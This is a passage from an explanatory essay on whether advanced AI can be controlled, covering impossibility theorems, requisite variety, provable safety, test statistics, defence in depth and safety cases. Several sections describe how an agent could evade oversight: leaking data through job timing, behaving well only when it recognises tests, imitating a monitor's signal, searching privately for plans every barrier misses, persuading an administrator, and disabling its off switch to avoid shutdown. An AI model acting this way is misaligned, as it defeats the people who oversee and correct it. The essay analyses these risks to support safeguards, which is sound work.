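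Gumbau Mezquita's other reason is a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950. No algorithm can decide, for every logical statement, whether it holds in all finite structures. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that nobody can write a general procedure for certifying safety across all possible finite hardware configurations. He presents this as an answer to Melo and colleagues, since a system that modifies itself might end up in any of those configurations.

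But a developer doesn't need a guarantee for every finite machine, including machines larger than the Earth. If size is capped, the number of configurations is finite and the question becomes decidable again, although the search would still take far too long to be practical. Like Rice's theorem, the result also leaves open whether a particular safety requirement has a short proof that covers machines of every size.

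The paper's most ambitious claim is about self-improvement. Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its successor. If the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe, and meets some technical conditions, then no algorithm can tell for every program whether the next change will alter its safety status. He gets this result by applying Rice's theorem again, this time to the property of keeping the same safety status. He concludes that people can certify lasting safety only for a system that has stopped changing what it does, and that such a system is no longer general. He calls this the "Safety-Generality Dichotomy".

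That last step does not follow. Suppose a program counts as safe if it always answers with a number from 0 to 100, and the rule for self-modification changes every answer of 0 to 1, every 1 to 0, and every other answer to 1,000. A safe program that always answers 50 then becomes an unsafe one that always answers 1,000, so the rule meets the theorem's conditions, and no algorithm can predict the result for every program. But a program that always answers 0 will switch between 0 and 1 forever, and we can prove that it stays safe.

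A chess engine that keeps improving behind an unchanged move checker is a less artificial example. Gumbau Mezquita grants that his theorem doesn't apply if developers restrict self-modification to a small, fixed set of changes, though the system would then lose some of its ability to improve. The theorem has no bearing on how much it would lose, which is the important question.

He also argues that people can't solve the problem by having one AI supervise another. A supervisor able to analyse a general system must also be general, so it needs its own supervisor, and so on without end. This objection would be strong if supervisors had to work out the system's whole behaviour themselves, but it is weaker if the system has to supply a proof and the supervisor only has to check it.

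His warning about testing is sound. For any series of tests, he constructs a system that, at every stage of its development, passes all the tests so far and fails on the next input. He then extends this to every checker that finishes in finite time, arguing that it can examine only finitely many of a system's responses. But checkers that read code aren't limited in this way, just as a short proof can show that the sum of two even numbers is always even without testing any pairs.

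### Yampolskiy's wider case

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) draws on arguments and expert opinions from several fields, rather than a single theorem. He concludes that people can't fully control advanced AI and can at best make it "safer", never completely safe. He concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that improves itself, because a solution to that would also cover the easier cases. He accepts that people can fully verify and control a program that plays noughts and crosses.

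One argument is about the burden of proof. Computer scientists normally check that a problem doesn't belong to a class known to be unsolvable before they spend years on it. Yampolskiy could find no proof, or even a rigorous argument, that the control problem can be solved. He also found no rigorous argument that it can't be, and he quotes Yudkowsky's warning that calling safe AI impossible makes a claim about every design anyone will ever think of.

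The burden of proof should depend on what people are trying to decide. The lack of a proof that the control problem is solvable is weak evidence that control is impossible. But it's reasonable to ask developers for strong evidence of safety before they switch on a particular superintelligence, because everyone else would bear the consequences of a mistake.

Yampolskiy also uses the four kinds of command to argue that neither keeping control nor handing it to the AI provides both control and safety. Under explicit control, a self-driving car obeys an order to stop even in the middle of the motorway. Under delegated control, it stops at a gym without being told to, because it calculates that the passenger needs the exercise. He argues that people who stay in control may give foolish or malicious orders, while people who hand control to the AI no longer have it.

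In practice, people divide control between person and machine, but this dilemma assumes that one or the other holds all of it. The passenger could let the car choose the route but keep a brake pedal that always works, and a city could limit the speed of all cars, whoever is driving. Such arrangements still require limits that hold, so the problem remains, but the dilemma doesn't show that it is unsolvable.

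Yampolskiy also requires complete safety, writing that there is no such thing as partial safety where the impact could be existential. No engineered system is completely safe, so by this standard people have never controlled anything dangerous. The standard also doesn't distinguish a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe from a one-in-a-billion chance, though the two would justify very different decisions. His argument is strongest over the long run, since even a very small failure rate adds up over enough decisions.

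### Does a controller have to match what it controls?

A further argument for impossibility comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. In 1956 the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby published the law of requisite variety. In the form given by Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, it reads:

*V*(*E*) ≥ *V*(*D*) − *V*(*R*) − *K*

*V* is variety, the logarithm of the number of different states something can take. *D* is the set of disturbances, *R* is the set of responses the controller can make, and *E* is the set of outcomes the controller is meant to keep steady. *K* is buffering, meaning anything that reduces the disturbances before the controller has to respond.

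Suppose water flows into a tank at any whole number of litres a minute from 1 to 8, and an operator wants the net flow to be the same every minute. Her drain has two settings, which remove 0 or 4 litres a minute. If she shuts the drain for inflows of 1 to 4 and opens it for 5 to 8, the net flow still varies from 1 to 4 litres a minute. She can't do better, because she must use the same setting for at least four of the eight inflows, and each of those gives a different net flow. In logarithms to base 2, the disturbances have a variety of 3 and her responses have a variety of 1, so the outcomes have a variety of at least 2, which means at least four outcomes.

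She could add more drain settings, or she could build a small reservoir upstream that releases water at only two rates, 4 or 8 litres a minute. If she opens the drain at the higher rate, the net flow is always 4 litres a minute. The reservoir supplies a *K* of 2, which lowers the minimum variety of outcomes to 0, meaning a single outcome.

| | Variety of inflows | Variety of responses | Buffering | Minimum variety of outcomes |
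|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drain only | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 (four net flows) |
| Drain and reservoir | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 (one net flow) |

Writers often leave out the buffering. *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* (2014), for example, says that a controller must be at least as complex as the system it tries to control. If that were true, people could never control a superintelligence, which by definition can do many more things than they can think of responses to. But Principia Cybernetica Web says this stronger version is not true in general. Its example is a bacterium that copes with a complicated environment using only two actions, speeding up or slowing down its random movements.

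For a superintelligence, sandboxes and permissions serve the same purpose as the reservoir. The operators of Armstrong and Levinstein's share-picking AI face only about ten bits of variety, however intelligent the AI is, while a page of free text could expose them to thousands. A gatekeeper who refuses every program that comes without a proof also responds to an enormous range of programs in the same way, with the same harmless result.

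The law does explain why limits get harder to maintain as a system becomes more useful. Each new tool or channel removes some of the buffering, which people then have to make up for with their own responses. Chin and colleagues add that only the variety a controller will actually use matters. An off switch doesn't help operators who would be too frightened or too busy to press it.

### Proofs about models of the world

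The same mathematics can also support control. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that no AI, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. A proof may be extremely hard to find but easy to check. Few people could quickly find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to give 8,051, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 works. A simple, reliable program could therefore check a superintelligence's proof that its proposed action is safe, so people wouldn't have to trust the system or understand how it found the proof.

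Tegmark and Omohundro want software to carry proofs that it meets stated requirements, and hardware to run only software that has such proofs. A similar check would be required before laboratory machines make DNA or drones take off. A terrorist who wanted an AI to design and spread a virus would then face a separate barrier at each stage.

The most difficult requirement would be something like "don't drive humanity extinct", which nobody knows how to state formally. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with simpler ones, such as preventing anyone from entering a computer system without valid credentials. People have already written an entire small operating-system core, seL4, and proved properties of it, but this took enormous effort. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to make such work routine. They also expect that the powerful systems people use will generally not be neural networks, which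 are too messy inside to verify. Instead, AI would discover useful methods and rewrite them as code that people can check. Today's leading systems are neural networks, so the plan would replace the technology that made them so capable.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader family of designs with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least proves a limit on the probability that it won't.

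They argue that testing can't provide this kind of assurance. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safety measures within a day of its release. Theory can add assurance, as it did in bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but once engineers understood the mechanics better, the failure rate fell below 0.4 per cent per decade.

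The main objection is that a proof about a model guarantees safety in the real world only if the model's assumptions are true. Suppose a company wants to guarantee that a warehouse robot will not hit anyone. Its world model assumes that people move at no more than 3 metres a second, and the verifier proves that the robot can always stop in time. If a worker then falls off a ladder into the robot's path at 6 metres a second, the robot may hit him even though the proof is valid, because the assumption about speed was false.

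Dalrymple and colleagues partly anticipate this. They want world models to represent uncertainty and, where feasible, to overestimate the range of what might happen. If the company assumed that people could move at 12 metres a second, the guarantee would cover the falling worker even if nobody had thought of ladders. It would not cover a patch of oil that doubles the robot's stopping distance, unless the model also allowed for slippery floors.

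This weakens the claim that a superintelligence can't do what is provably impossible. If it found a physical or psychological effect that the world model left out, it could cause harm without contradicting any theorem. Similarly, the designers of the Millennium Bridge could have proved that their model of the bridge would not sway, and the real bridge would still have swayed, because the model left out how walkers adjust their steps.

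Proofs are most dependable for things built to match a simple model, such as a computer chip or a program that checks passwords, so they can strengthen many of the barriers around a superintelligence. But proving that a new drug is safe would require an accurate model of the human body, and proving that a message won't manipulate its reader would require an accurate model of the reader's mind.

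## How do unknown unknowns differ from known unknowns, and what can be done about them?

A proof that a warehouse robot will always stop in time can fail because the robot's designers left something out of their model of the warehouse. If they know that floors are sometimes slippery but not how slippery they get, they can measure the floor or assume the worst. But if it has never occurred to them that the floor matters, they have no reason to do either.

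### What is missing from the list

Suppose a company forbids its AI agent to send customers' data outside the company, and enforces this limit with a filter that checks every outgoing message. The company's engineers know that the filter will sometimes miss an account number written out in words, but they don't know how often. This miss rate is a known unknown. The engineers can estimate it, test their estimate, and make somebody responsible for lowering it.

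Now suppose the agent also decides when its jobs run, and an outsider who sees the timing could read a message in it, as in Morse code. If nobody at the company has thought of this leak, nobody has estimated it, tested for it, or been made responsible for preventing it. The leak is an unknown unknown for the company until somebody there describes it.

The difference affects how people calculate risk. An analyst lists the outcomes she can think of and divides 100 per cent probability among them. She might give 98 per cent to no leak this year, 1.5 per cent to a leak through the filter and 0.5 per cent to an employee switching the filter off. These figures add up to 100, so she has given the timing leak a probability of zero without considering it. She could add an entry for "something else" and give it 1 per cent, but she couldn't write a test for it or say how much damage it would do.

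*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) explains that the "uncertainty" economist Frank Knight described in 1921 concerns events that people can list but can't assign probabilities to. The paper argues that advanced AI presents a deeper difficulty, because people can't even list all the possible events.

| | Can people list the outcome? | Can they calculate its probability? | Example |
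|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable risk | Yes | Yes | The filter misses an account number written in words |
| Knight's uncertainty | Yes | No | A foreign government bribes an employee to switch the filter off |
| Unknown unknown | No | No | Data leaks in a way nobody has thought of |

The missed account number and the bribe are both known unknowns. The company has no records from which to calculate the chance of a bribe, but it can make a rough guess, test whether one employee could switch off the filter alone, and put someone in charge of preventing it.

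Whether a danger is unknown also depends on who is looking for it. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, use the Rumsfeld matrix, a classification named after the former American defence secretary. It includes "unknown knowns", which are dangers that some specialists understand but the people running the tests overlook. The swaying of the Millennium Bridge was arguably one of these, since a few engineers already knew of the effect. Unknown knowns are probably the easiest unknowns to address, because somebody already understands them.

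### What a clean test record proves

Suppose the engineers give the agent 3,000 chances to break its limit, and it never does. If the limit failed 0.1 per cent of the time, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 trials would be 0.999<sup>3,000</sup>, or just under 5 per cent. A higher failure rate would make that result even less likely, so the engineers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is at most 0.1 per cent. In general, after *n* trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate at 95 per cent confidence is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

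At a million decisions a day, a breach rate of 0.1 per cent would mean 1,000 breaches a day. The true rate may be far lower, but 3,000 trials aren't enough to show that. The engineers would need about 300 billion clean trials to demonstrate a rate of about one in a hundred billion, which is low enough for a billion decisions. At a thousand trials a second, these would take nine and a half years, and the engineers would have to run them again for each new model.

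An important strength of the rule of three is that its bound covers breaches from any cause, including causes nobody has thought of. But the engineers have to recognise a breach when it happens. If the agent leaked data through the timing of its jobs while they were reading its messages, they would record no breach.

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered software that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. One copy would run for about 1.14 million years, on average, before it failed. Testing 10,000 copies at the same time would reduce the wait to 114 years, but a single failure would still be too little evidence for a confident estimate of the failure rate.

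Repairing faults as they appear doesn't get around this, because the common faults show up first and each one that remains takes longer to find. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which researchers removed faults from a program one at a time. The program's chance of failing on each input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. A system that handles ten inputs a second would need a chance of about 3 in 10<sup>15</sup> per input to meet the target of one failure in a billion missions. If the improvement continued at the same rate, engineers would have to remove 23 faults, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

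The same calculation gives shorter testing times for systems that make few decisions. If a program received only one input a month and engineers could test each input in a tenth of a second, the average wait for a failure during testing would fall to 16 days. This favours limits that apply to a few important acts, such as releasing a large payment. But Butler and Finelli warn that slower systems usually take longer to test, and that someone has to check whether each answer was right. Checking an AI system's plan could take an expert several days.

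Later work on software supports their conclusion. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood argues that people can scientifically justify claims of only "relatively modest" levels of reliability. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 also recognises that engineers can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability through statistical testing.

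### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A tester can learn more from each trial by measuring how close it came to failing. A language model may answer the same query differently each time, so a query that produced a harmless answer once might produce a harmful one once in a thousand attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the probability of a harmful answer to each query instead of recording whether a single answer was harmful.

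They found that the chance of a harmful answer from the worst query in a set rises in a regular way as the set grows. If *p* is that chance and *n* is the number of queries, −ln *p* shrinks roughly as a power of *n*. In the invented example below, −ln *p* halves each time *n* grows tenfold.

| Number of queries | −ln *p* for the worst query | Chance that it produces a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
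| 10 | 16 | 1 in 9 million |
| 100 | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 55 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 1 in 7 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 1 in 3 |

If this pattern holds, a tester who runs 100 queries once each has less than a 1 per cent chance of seeing any harmful answer, while 100,000 users with one query each would see about nine in total. The tester can predict this from the small set by measuring how likely the worst queries in it are to produce a harmful answer, then extending the trend to 100,000 queries.

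Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true figure in 86 per cent of misuse cases. Across a wider set of forecasts for the worst query, the method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

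This improves on counting failures, but only for known unknowns, because the tester has to define the harmful behaviour before measuring its probability. The method also assumes that users' queries resemble the test queries, and the experiments covered only attackers who don't adapt to what the model does.

### How much of the list is still missing?

Statisticians can also estimate how often new kinds of failure will turn up, without knowing what they are. I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited its central idea to Alan Turing. Suppose developers have sorted 200 recorded failures of an AI system by kind, and 30 of them are the only example of their kind. The Good–Turing estimate is that the next failure has a 30/200, or 15 per cent, chance of being of a new kind.

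To see why, imagine that each of the 200 failures in turn had come last. In 30 of those cases, the last failure would have been of a kind the developers had not seen before. The next failure should therefore have about a 15 per cent chance of being a new kind.

The estimate gives the analyst's "something else" a probability based on some evidence. If the figure falls from 15 per cent to 2 per cent over a year of testing, there are probably few common surprises left to find. But the result depends on how finely the developers sort failures. Almost every failure is new if they treat each different wording as a new kind, and none is if they file them all under "the agent broke a rule". The estimate also doesn't measure severity, and the 200 could not include a failure that left nobody able to record it.

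### When tests differ from use

The rule of three and the Good–Turing estimate both assume that real use resembles the tests. Suppose a limit never fails on short tasks but fails on one long task in twenty. Engineers who test only short tasks can run a million trials without seeing a failure. If a fifth of customers' tasks are long, the limit will fail on 1 per cent of all tasks.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff who used a new model for long tasks saw failures that the company's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI suspended access, built new tests from the failures and began to monitor whole sequences of actions. It also concluded that tests should match the mix and length of real tasks. OpenAI had turned an unknown unknown into a known one, which is how engineers in most fields learn. This worked because the failures were mild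 enough for people to stop the model and study them.

A system that recognises tests poses a worse problem, because better sampling of tasks doesn't solve it. Suppose an agent breaks its limit in 5 per cent of real cases but never in a test it recognises, and it recognises 99 per cent of tests. In 3,000 trials, the engineers should expect only 1.5 breaches, and they have a 22 per cent chance of seeing none. If they see none, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.1 per cent, although the true rate is fifty times higher. If the agent recognises every test, no number of trials will reveal the breaches. The Good–Turing estimate fails for the same reason, since tests never record the kinds of failure that occur only in real use.

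### What existing tests look for

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 benchmarks, or standard tests, for AI safety and sorted them by the kind of danger each one looks for.

| Kind of danger | What the benchmark does | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Known known | Measures a documented failure, usually with prepared questions | 170 |
| Known unknown | Searches for new examples of an expected kind of failure | 33 |
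| Unknown known | Tests for a problem that researchers understand but safety testers usually overlook | 5 |
| Unknown unknown | Explores in the hope of finding failures nobody expected | 2 |

In one of the two exploratory studies, language models wrote the test questions, which revealed tendencies the researchers hadn't anticipated, including telling users what they wanted to hear. The other, LLMArena, let several AI agents interact and found harmful behaviour that appears only in groups. People can therefore search for unknown unknowns to some extent by creating varied situations and watching for unexpected behaviour.

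The counts probably exaggerate the neglect. Yu and colleagues describe them as indicative. Benchmarks are also repeatable tests, so they suit failures that people can already describe, while much of the search for surprises happens in red-teaming, in which people or AI systems attack a model to find its faults. Even so, other figures from the review suggest overconfidence. Only 34 per cent of the benchmarks state which risks they leave out, and 68 per cent test single exchanges, although agents now work through long tasks.

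Company policies had a similar gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. They concentrated on familiar risks, such as biological weapons and hacking. The scores measure written promises, so a company may do more than it promised. Several have also changed their practices since the Hugging Face attack.

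A short list of dangers can be a warning sign, because people may understand an area too poorly to say what its problems are. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) compiles unsolved problems in the field and cautions that the areas where it lists few are not necessarily in better shape.

### Imagining disasters in advance

Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those that people have observed, those that people have imagined, and those known only to God. Given enough time, every possible catastrophe would be observed. They propose "dark speculation" as a way to imagine more of them before they happen.

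Their model is a request that the American government's terrorism insurance programme sends to insurers. It describes a car bomb that spreads radioactive material from a particular street corner in Atlanta, with the date and wind specified. No such attack has happened, but the insurers have to estimate what it would cost them in damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers.

For AI, an agency would write a detailed story of a catastrophe and send it to a group of underwriters, who price risks for a living. They would estimate how likely the catastrophe is and how much damage it would do, taking account of any real incidents. The agency would combine their estimates into a new figure for the overall risk, publish it with the story, and start on the next story. Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and underwriters to work independently. They also want each story to include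 an earlier decision that could have prevented the disaster, which could help people find where to add safeguards.

For example, suppose, using invented numbers, that AI incidents have so far occurred once every two years and cost £20 million each. Based on history alone, the expected loss is £10 million a year. The writers then describe two disasters. The underwriters give the first a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 and a cost of £50 billion, and the second a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 and a cost of £200 billion. These add £50 million and £20 million a year, raising the expected loss to £80 million. An analyst who used only the historical figure would make what Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius mistake, which is to assume that nothing can be worse than the worst event on record.

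The weak point is the underwriters' probabilities. Underwriters can learn from fires and car crashes because these happen often, but there has been no series of AI catastrophes to show whether 1 in 1,000 was a good estimate. The stories are also too specific to price as written. A bomb on that exact corner at that exact time is almost impossible, so the underwriters have to price a wider class of similar attacks, and two of them may have very different classes in mind. Carpenter and colleagues recognise that they need to establish how much of a story's detail matters.

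They also accept that their method can't eliminate the third group. With a superintelligence, that group could be large, because they would have to imagine the plans of something far better at planning than they are. They may do better to focus on results. A weak chess player can't predict how a grandmaster will beat her, but she knows she will probably lose. In the same way, people can imagine that a system has escaped its sandbox, or that its off switch no longer works, and prepare for that without knowing how it happened.

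### Safeguards that don't need a list

Engineers have long protected against failures whose causes they can't foresee. The simplest protection is a safety margin. If a designer expects a bridge to carry at most 100 tonnes but makes it strong enough for 300, it will survive a load of 250 tonnes, whether that comes from a crowd, a convoy of lorries or something she never imagined.

The margin covers any cause that acts through the quantity she allowed for. It did not help the Millennium Bridge, where the problem was the rhythm of people's steps rather than their weight. Yu and colleagues suggest similar margins for AI, treating the failure rate on a benchmark as the lowest plausible rate in real use. Stelling and colleagues want companies to set their capability thresholds early, since dangerous abilities may appear unexpectedly. A company might add a safeguard when a model can do half of what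 would make that safeguard essential. This would help if the model improved faster than expected at a skill the company was measuring, but not if the danger came from a skill it wasn't measuring.

A fail-safe system is designed to enter a harmless state when a safeguard fails, even if nobody predicted the cause. In a train's air brake, pressure in a pipe holds the brakes off. If the pipe leaks, the pressure drops and the train stops. An AI agent's access could work the same way. Its permissions might expire every hour unless an operator renews them, and its network connection might close whenever the monitoring software stops sending a signal.

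This works only if the system has a harmless state to default to. An agent that writes reports can stop at any moment, but one that runs a power grid can't safely switch itself off, and neither can a car on a winding road. Air brakes also only have to handle accidental faults such as leaks, whereas a system with the goal of staying connected might learn to imitate the monitor's signal.

### Several barriers, one cause

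When no single safeguard is reliable enough, engineers use several, an approach they call defence in depth. OpenAI adopted it more widely after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes from the attack that the company should not rely on sandboxing alone. The company now combines sandboxes with monitoring and with training that makes models less likely to misbehave, so that if one layer fails, another may prevent the harm or raise an alarm.

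Suppose a harmful act has to get past a sandbox, a monitor and a human reviewer, each of which fails one time in 100. If their failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a million. But if a tenth of each barrier's failures come from a cause that defeats all three, such as a power cut or an administrator's mistake, they fail together about one time in 1,000.

| Number of barriers | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures share a cause |
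|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in a million | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | about 1 in 1,000 |

Barriers beyond the second add almost no protection if the same cause can make them all fail. Engineers would do better to look for what the barriers have in common, but they can't easily tell from experience whether they have found everything, because barriers that rarely fail together provide very little evidence about what could make them do so.

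Butler and Finelli examined this problem in software. Some designers have several teams write the same program separately and let the versions vote on the output, hoping that they won't all make the same mistake. Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can't establish that the versions fail independently at the levels of reliability required, and that the arguments for assuming they do are too weak. Programmers who have never met can still misread the same ambiguous instruction or forget to handle leap years. AI safeguards may have even more in common. For example, if a company uses one model as the agent and a copy of it as the monitor, the two are likely to have the same blind spots.

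A capable adversary can also be a common cause of failure, because it chooses which plans the barriers face. If each of the three independent barriers misses a different, random 1 per cent of all possible plans, about one plan in a million gets past all three. An agent that picks a plan at random will almost certainly fail, but one that can examine ten million plans and privately work out which would succeed will almost certainly find one that does. The barriers are still independent, but they fail together because the agent has searched for a plan that all three miss.

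How much this matters depends on what the agent knows. If it can test a plan only by trying it, the barriers will stop its first attempt 999,999 times out of a million, and operators who take the alarm seriously can shut it down before it tries again. To find a plan that works, it needs a way to test plans without setting off the alarm, such as by using the monitor's code or a good enough model of the reviewer. Hiding the details of safeguards from the agent and responding firmly to failed attempts therefore strengthen every safeguard. This protection weakens as the agent gets better at inferring what it hasn't seen.

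Barriers also help more if each takes a different ability to get past. A physical key, a software check and a reviewer in another building have few weaknesses in common. But if one administrator can issue the key, change the software and overrule the reviewer, an agent can get past all three by persuading her.

### Can a safety case be complete?

In other dangerous industries, companies use a safety case to explain why they believe a system is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A typical case starts with a general claim, divides it into narrower ones and supports each with evidence.

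In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) study a safety case for the claim that releasing a model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. The safety case divides this claim into two parts. The first is that the model would not significantly help attackers carry out conventional attacks, which developers can test by having people attempt those attacks with and without the model. The second is that the model poses no risk of novel attacks. This is a claim about unknown unknowns, so tests of known attacks cannot establish it.

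Most safety cases contain a step like this, though it may be less visible. If a company shows that it has dealt with ten hazards and concludes that its system is safe, it is also claiming that there is no eleventh. Even excellent evidence about each of the ten may give no support to that claim.

Even the visible parts of an argument need a lot of evidence. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of an argument with seven components, all of which had to be true. To be 95 per cent confident in its conclusion, they needed 99.3 per cent confidence in each component, since 0.993<sup>7</sup> is about 0.95. With 95 per cent confidence in each, they would have only 70 per cent confidence in the conclusion. A full case might have 100 components, each needing 99.95 per cent confidence. The calculation assumes that the components are independent and that no other argument supports the conclusion.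 Separate arguments for the same claim could lower the confidence needed in each component, provided that they don't all rest on the same mistake.

The chance that a safety argument is wrong can also matter far more than the risk calculated in it. Suppose a safety case puts the chance of disaster at one in a million, and reviewers are 99 per cent sure that its reasoning is sound. They think the chance could be one in 100 if the reasoning is wrong. The overall chance is then about one in 10,000, nearly all of it from the possibility of an error. Reducing the calculated risk to one in a billion would barely change the overall chance.

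Barrett and colleagues recommend a systematic search for "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt some part of the case. They want outsiders to take part with the explicit goal of finding flaws, because developers have blind spots about their own systems. This is a sensible response to unknown knowns, since outsiders may know things the developer doesn't. The search can also uncover some unknown unknowns, but the critics can't show that they have found them all. A case that has survived a long and hostile search still deserves more confidence than one that nobody has challenged. The Good–Turing estimate suggests a rough way to track progress. If the critics keep finding new kinds of objection, many more probably remain.

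OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring companies to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. Ideally these would amount to full safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The company acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings unexpected complexity. In November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, was unsure that the September proposal would be enough but thought carrying it out in full would put the industry "miles ahead" of its current practice.

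OpenAI is right about the comparison with aviation. Aircraft makers built up their list of hazards through decades of accident investigations, and a new airliner behaves much like the last one. A safety case for a training run concerns a model that doesn't exist yet and may have abilities that no earlier model had. OpenAI's guidelines include investigating incidents of misbehaviour. As in aviation, this should lengthen the list of known hazards over time, as long as people can recover from the incidents.

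A company can also design the training run so that its safety case has less to cover. OpenAI now says developers should train frontier models without live internet access. If that limit works, the safety case needn't list everything a model might do online, only the ways it might get online. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models search for those ways by trying to escape. This could turn up gaps that no human tester would think of, although the company has to trust the models to reveal every gap they find.

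## How much caution do unknown unknowns justify?

If no list of dangers is ever complete, people have to decide how much weight to give the dangers that are missing from it. One argument gives them enough weight to settle the matter:

1. Some of the ways in which a superintelligence could fail are ones that nobody can foresee.
2. Some of those failures would be irreversible.
3. More capable systems have more of them.
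4. Therefore people should wait before building one.

The conclusion needs a fourth premise, that waiting would reduce the danger enough to outweigh the drawbacks of delay. Most of the disagreement is about that premise, but the other three need checking too.

### Testing the premises

The first premise has the most support. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Michael Nielsen (2024) points out that if people can describe a route to catastrophe today, finding it doesn't take superhuman intelligence. Sceptics reasonably ask for a detailed scenario, but any scenario they get will leave out the plans that only a superintelligence would think of. Nielsen's example is the atomic bomb. To anyone who knew no nuclear physics, it would sound absurd that two lumps of metal, each light enough for one person to carry, could destroy a city if brought together in the right way.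 Even Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry to naval officers, was sure the bomb would never go off.

This doesn't prove that such routes exist. It does mean that the lack of a convincing scenario is only weak evidence against them.

The history of discovery also supports the premise. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord writes that if scientists in 1930 had listed the threats to humanity's survival over the next hundred years, they would have missed most of the ones he discusses. Nobody had discovered nuclear fission, and researchers didn't realise that a nuclear war could cause a nuclear winter until almost forty years after 1945. Ord estimates a roughly 1 in 30 chance that some unforeseen man-made danger will destroy humanity or its prospects within a century, compared with 1 in 10 for AI that doesn't share human aims.

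The 1 in 30 is a personal judgement, and it covers every technology, so it isn't an estimate of AI's unforeseen failures. In 2015 Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong put the chance of catastrophe from "unknown consequences" at 0.1 per cent, about 33 times lower. New dangers may also look worse than they are because people know little about them. Asteroids would seem more alarming if we had no record of how rarely large ones hit the Earth.

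The second premise is harder to test. People can fix most unforeseen failures, as engineers did when they fitted dampers to the Millennium Bridge. A superintelligence is different because its failure could make repair impossible, for example if it disabled its off switch. Nobody has seen this happen outside experiments. But the argument requires only that it be a realistic possibility, and it is one because a system might have reasons to avoid being shut down.

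The third premise is true of how many failures are possible, but not necessarily of how often they happen. A more capable system can find plans that its makers never considered, like the AI in the happiness story. But it may also be better at understanding and following instructions. Two of the strongest models in Biyani and colleagues' shutdown tests were among the most obedient. So greater capability might make failures rarer but also stranger and more damaging.

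### When the safety argument is wrong

A developer might answer all this with a safety case showing that the risk is tiny. But a possible flaw in a safety case can matter more than the risk calculated in it, and Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give the general formula:

*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | not *A*) × *P*(not *A*)

*X* means that the catastrophe happens and *A* means that the safety argument is sound. Suppose a company calculates a risk of one in a million. Its reviewers think there is a 1 per cent chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe if it does:

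*P*(*X*) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0005

The overall risk is about one in 2,000, or 500 times the calculated figure. The possible flaw accounts for 99.8 per cent of that risk. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, the risk equals an average of about four million deaths.

A 1 per cent chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in about 11 per cent of the statistical results.

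An argument can go wrong in its theory, in its model of the particular case or in its calculations. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb tested in 1954, had the right theory, but their model left out the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7. The bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they had predicted, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

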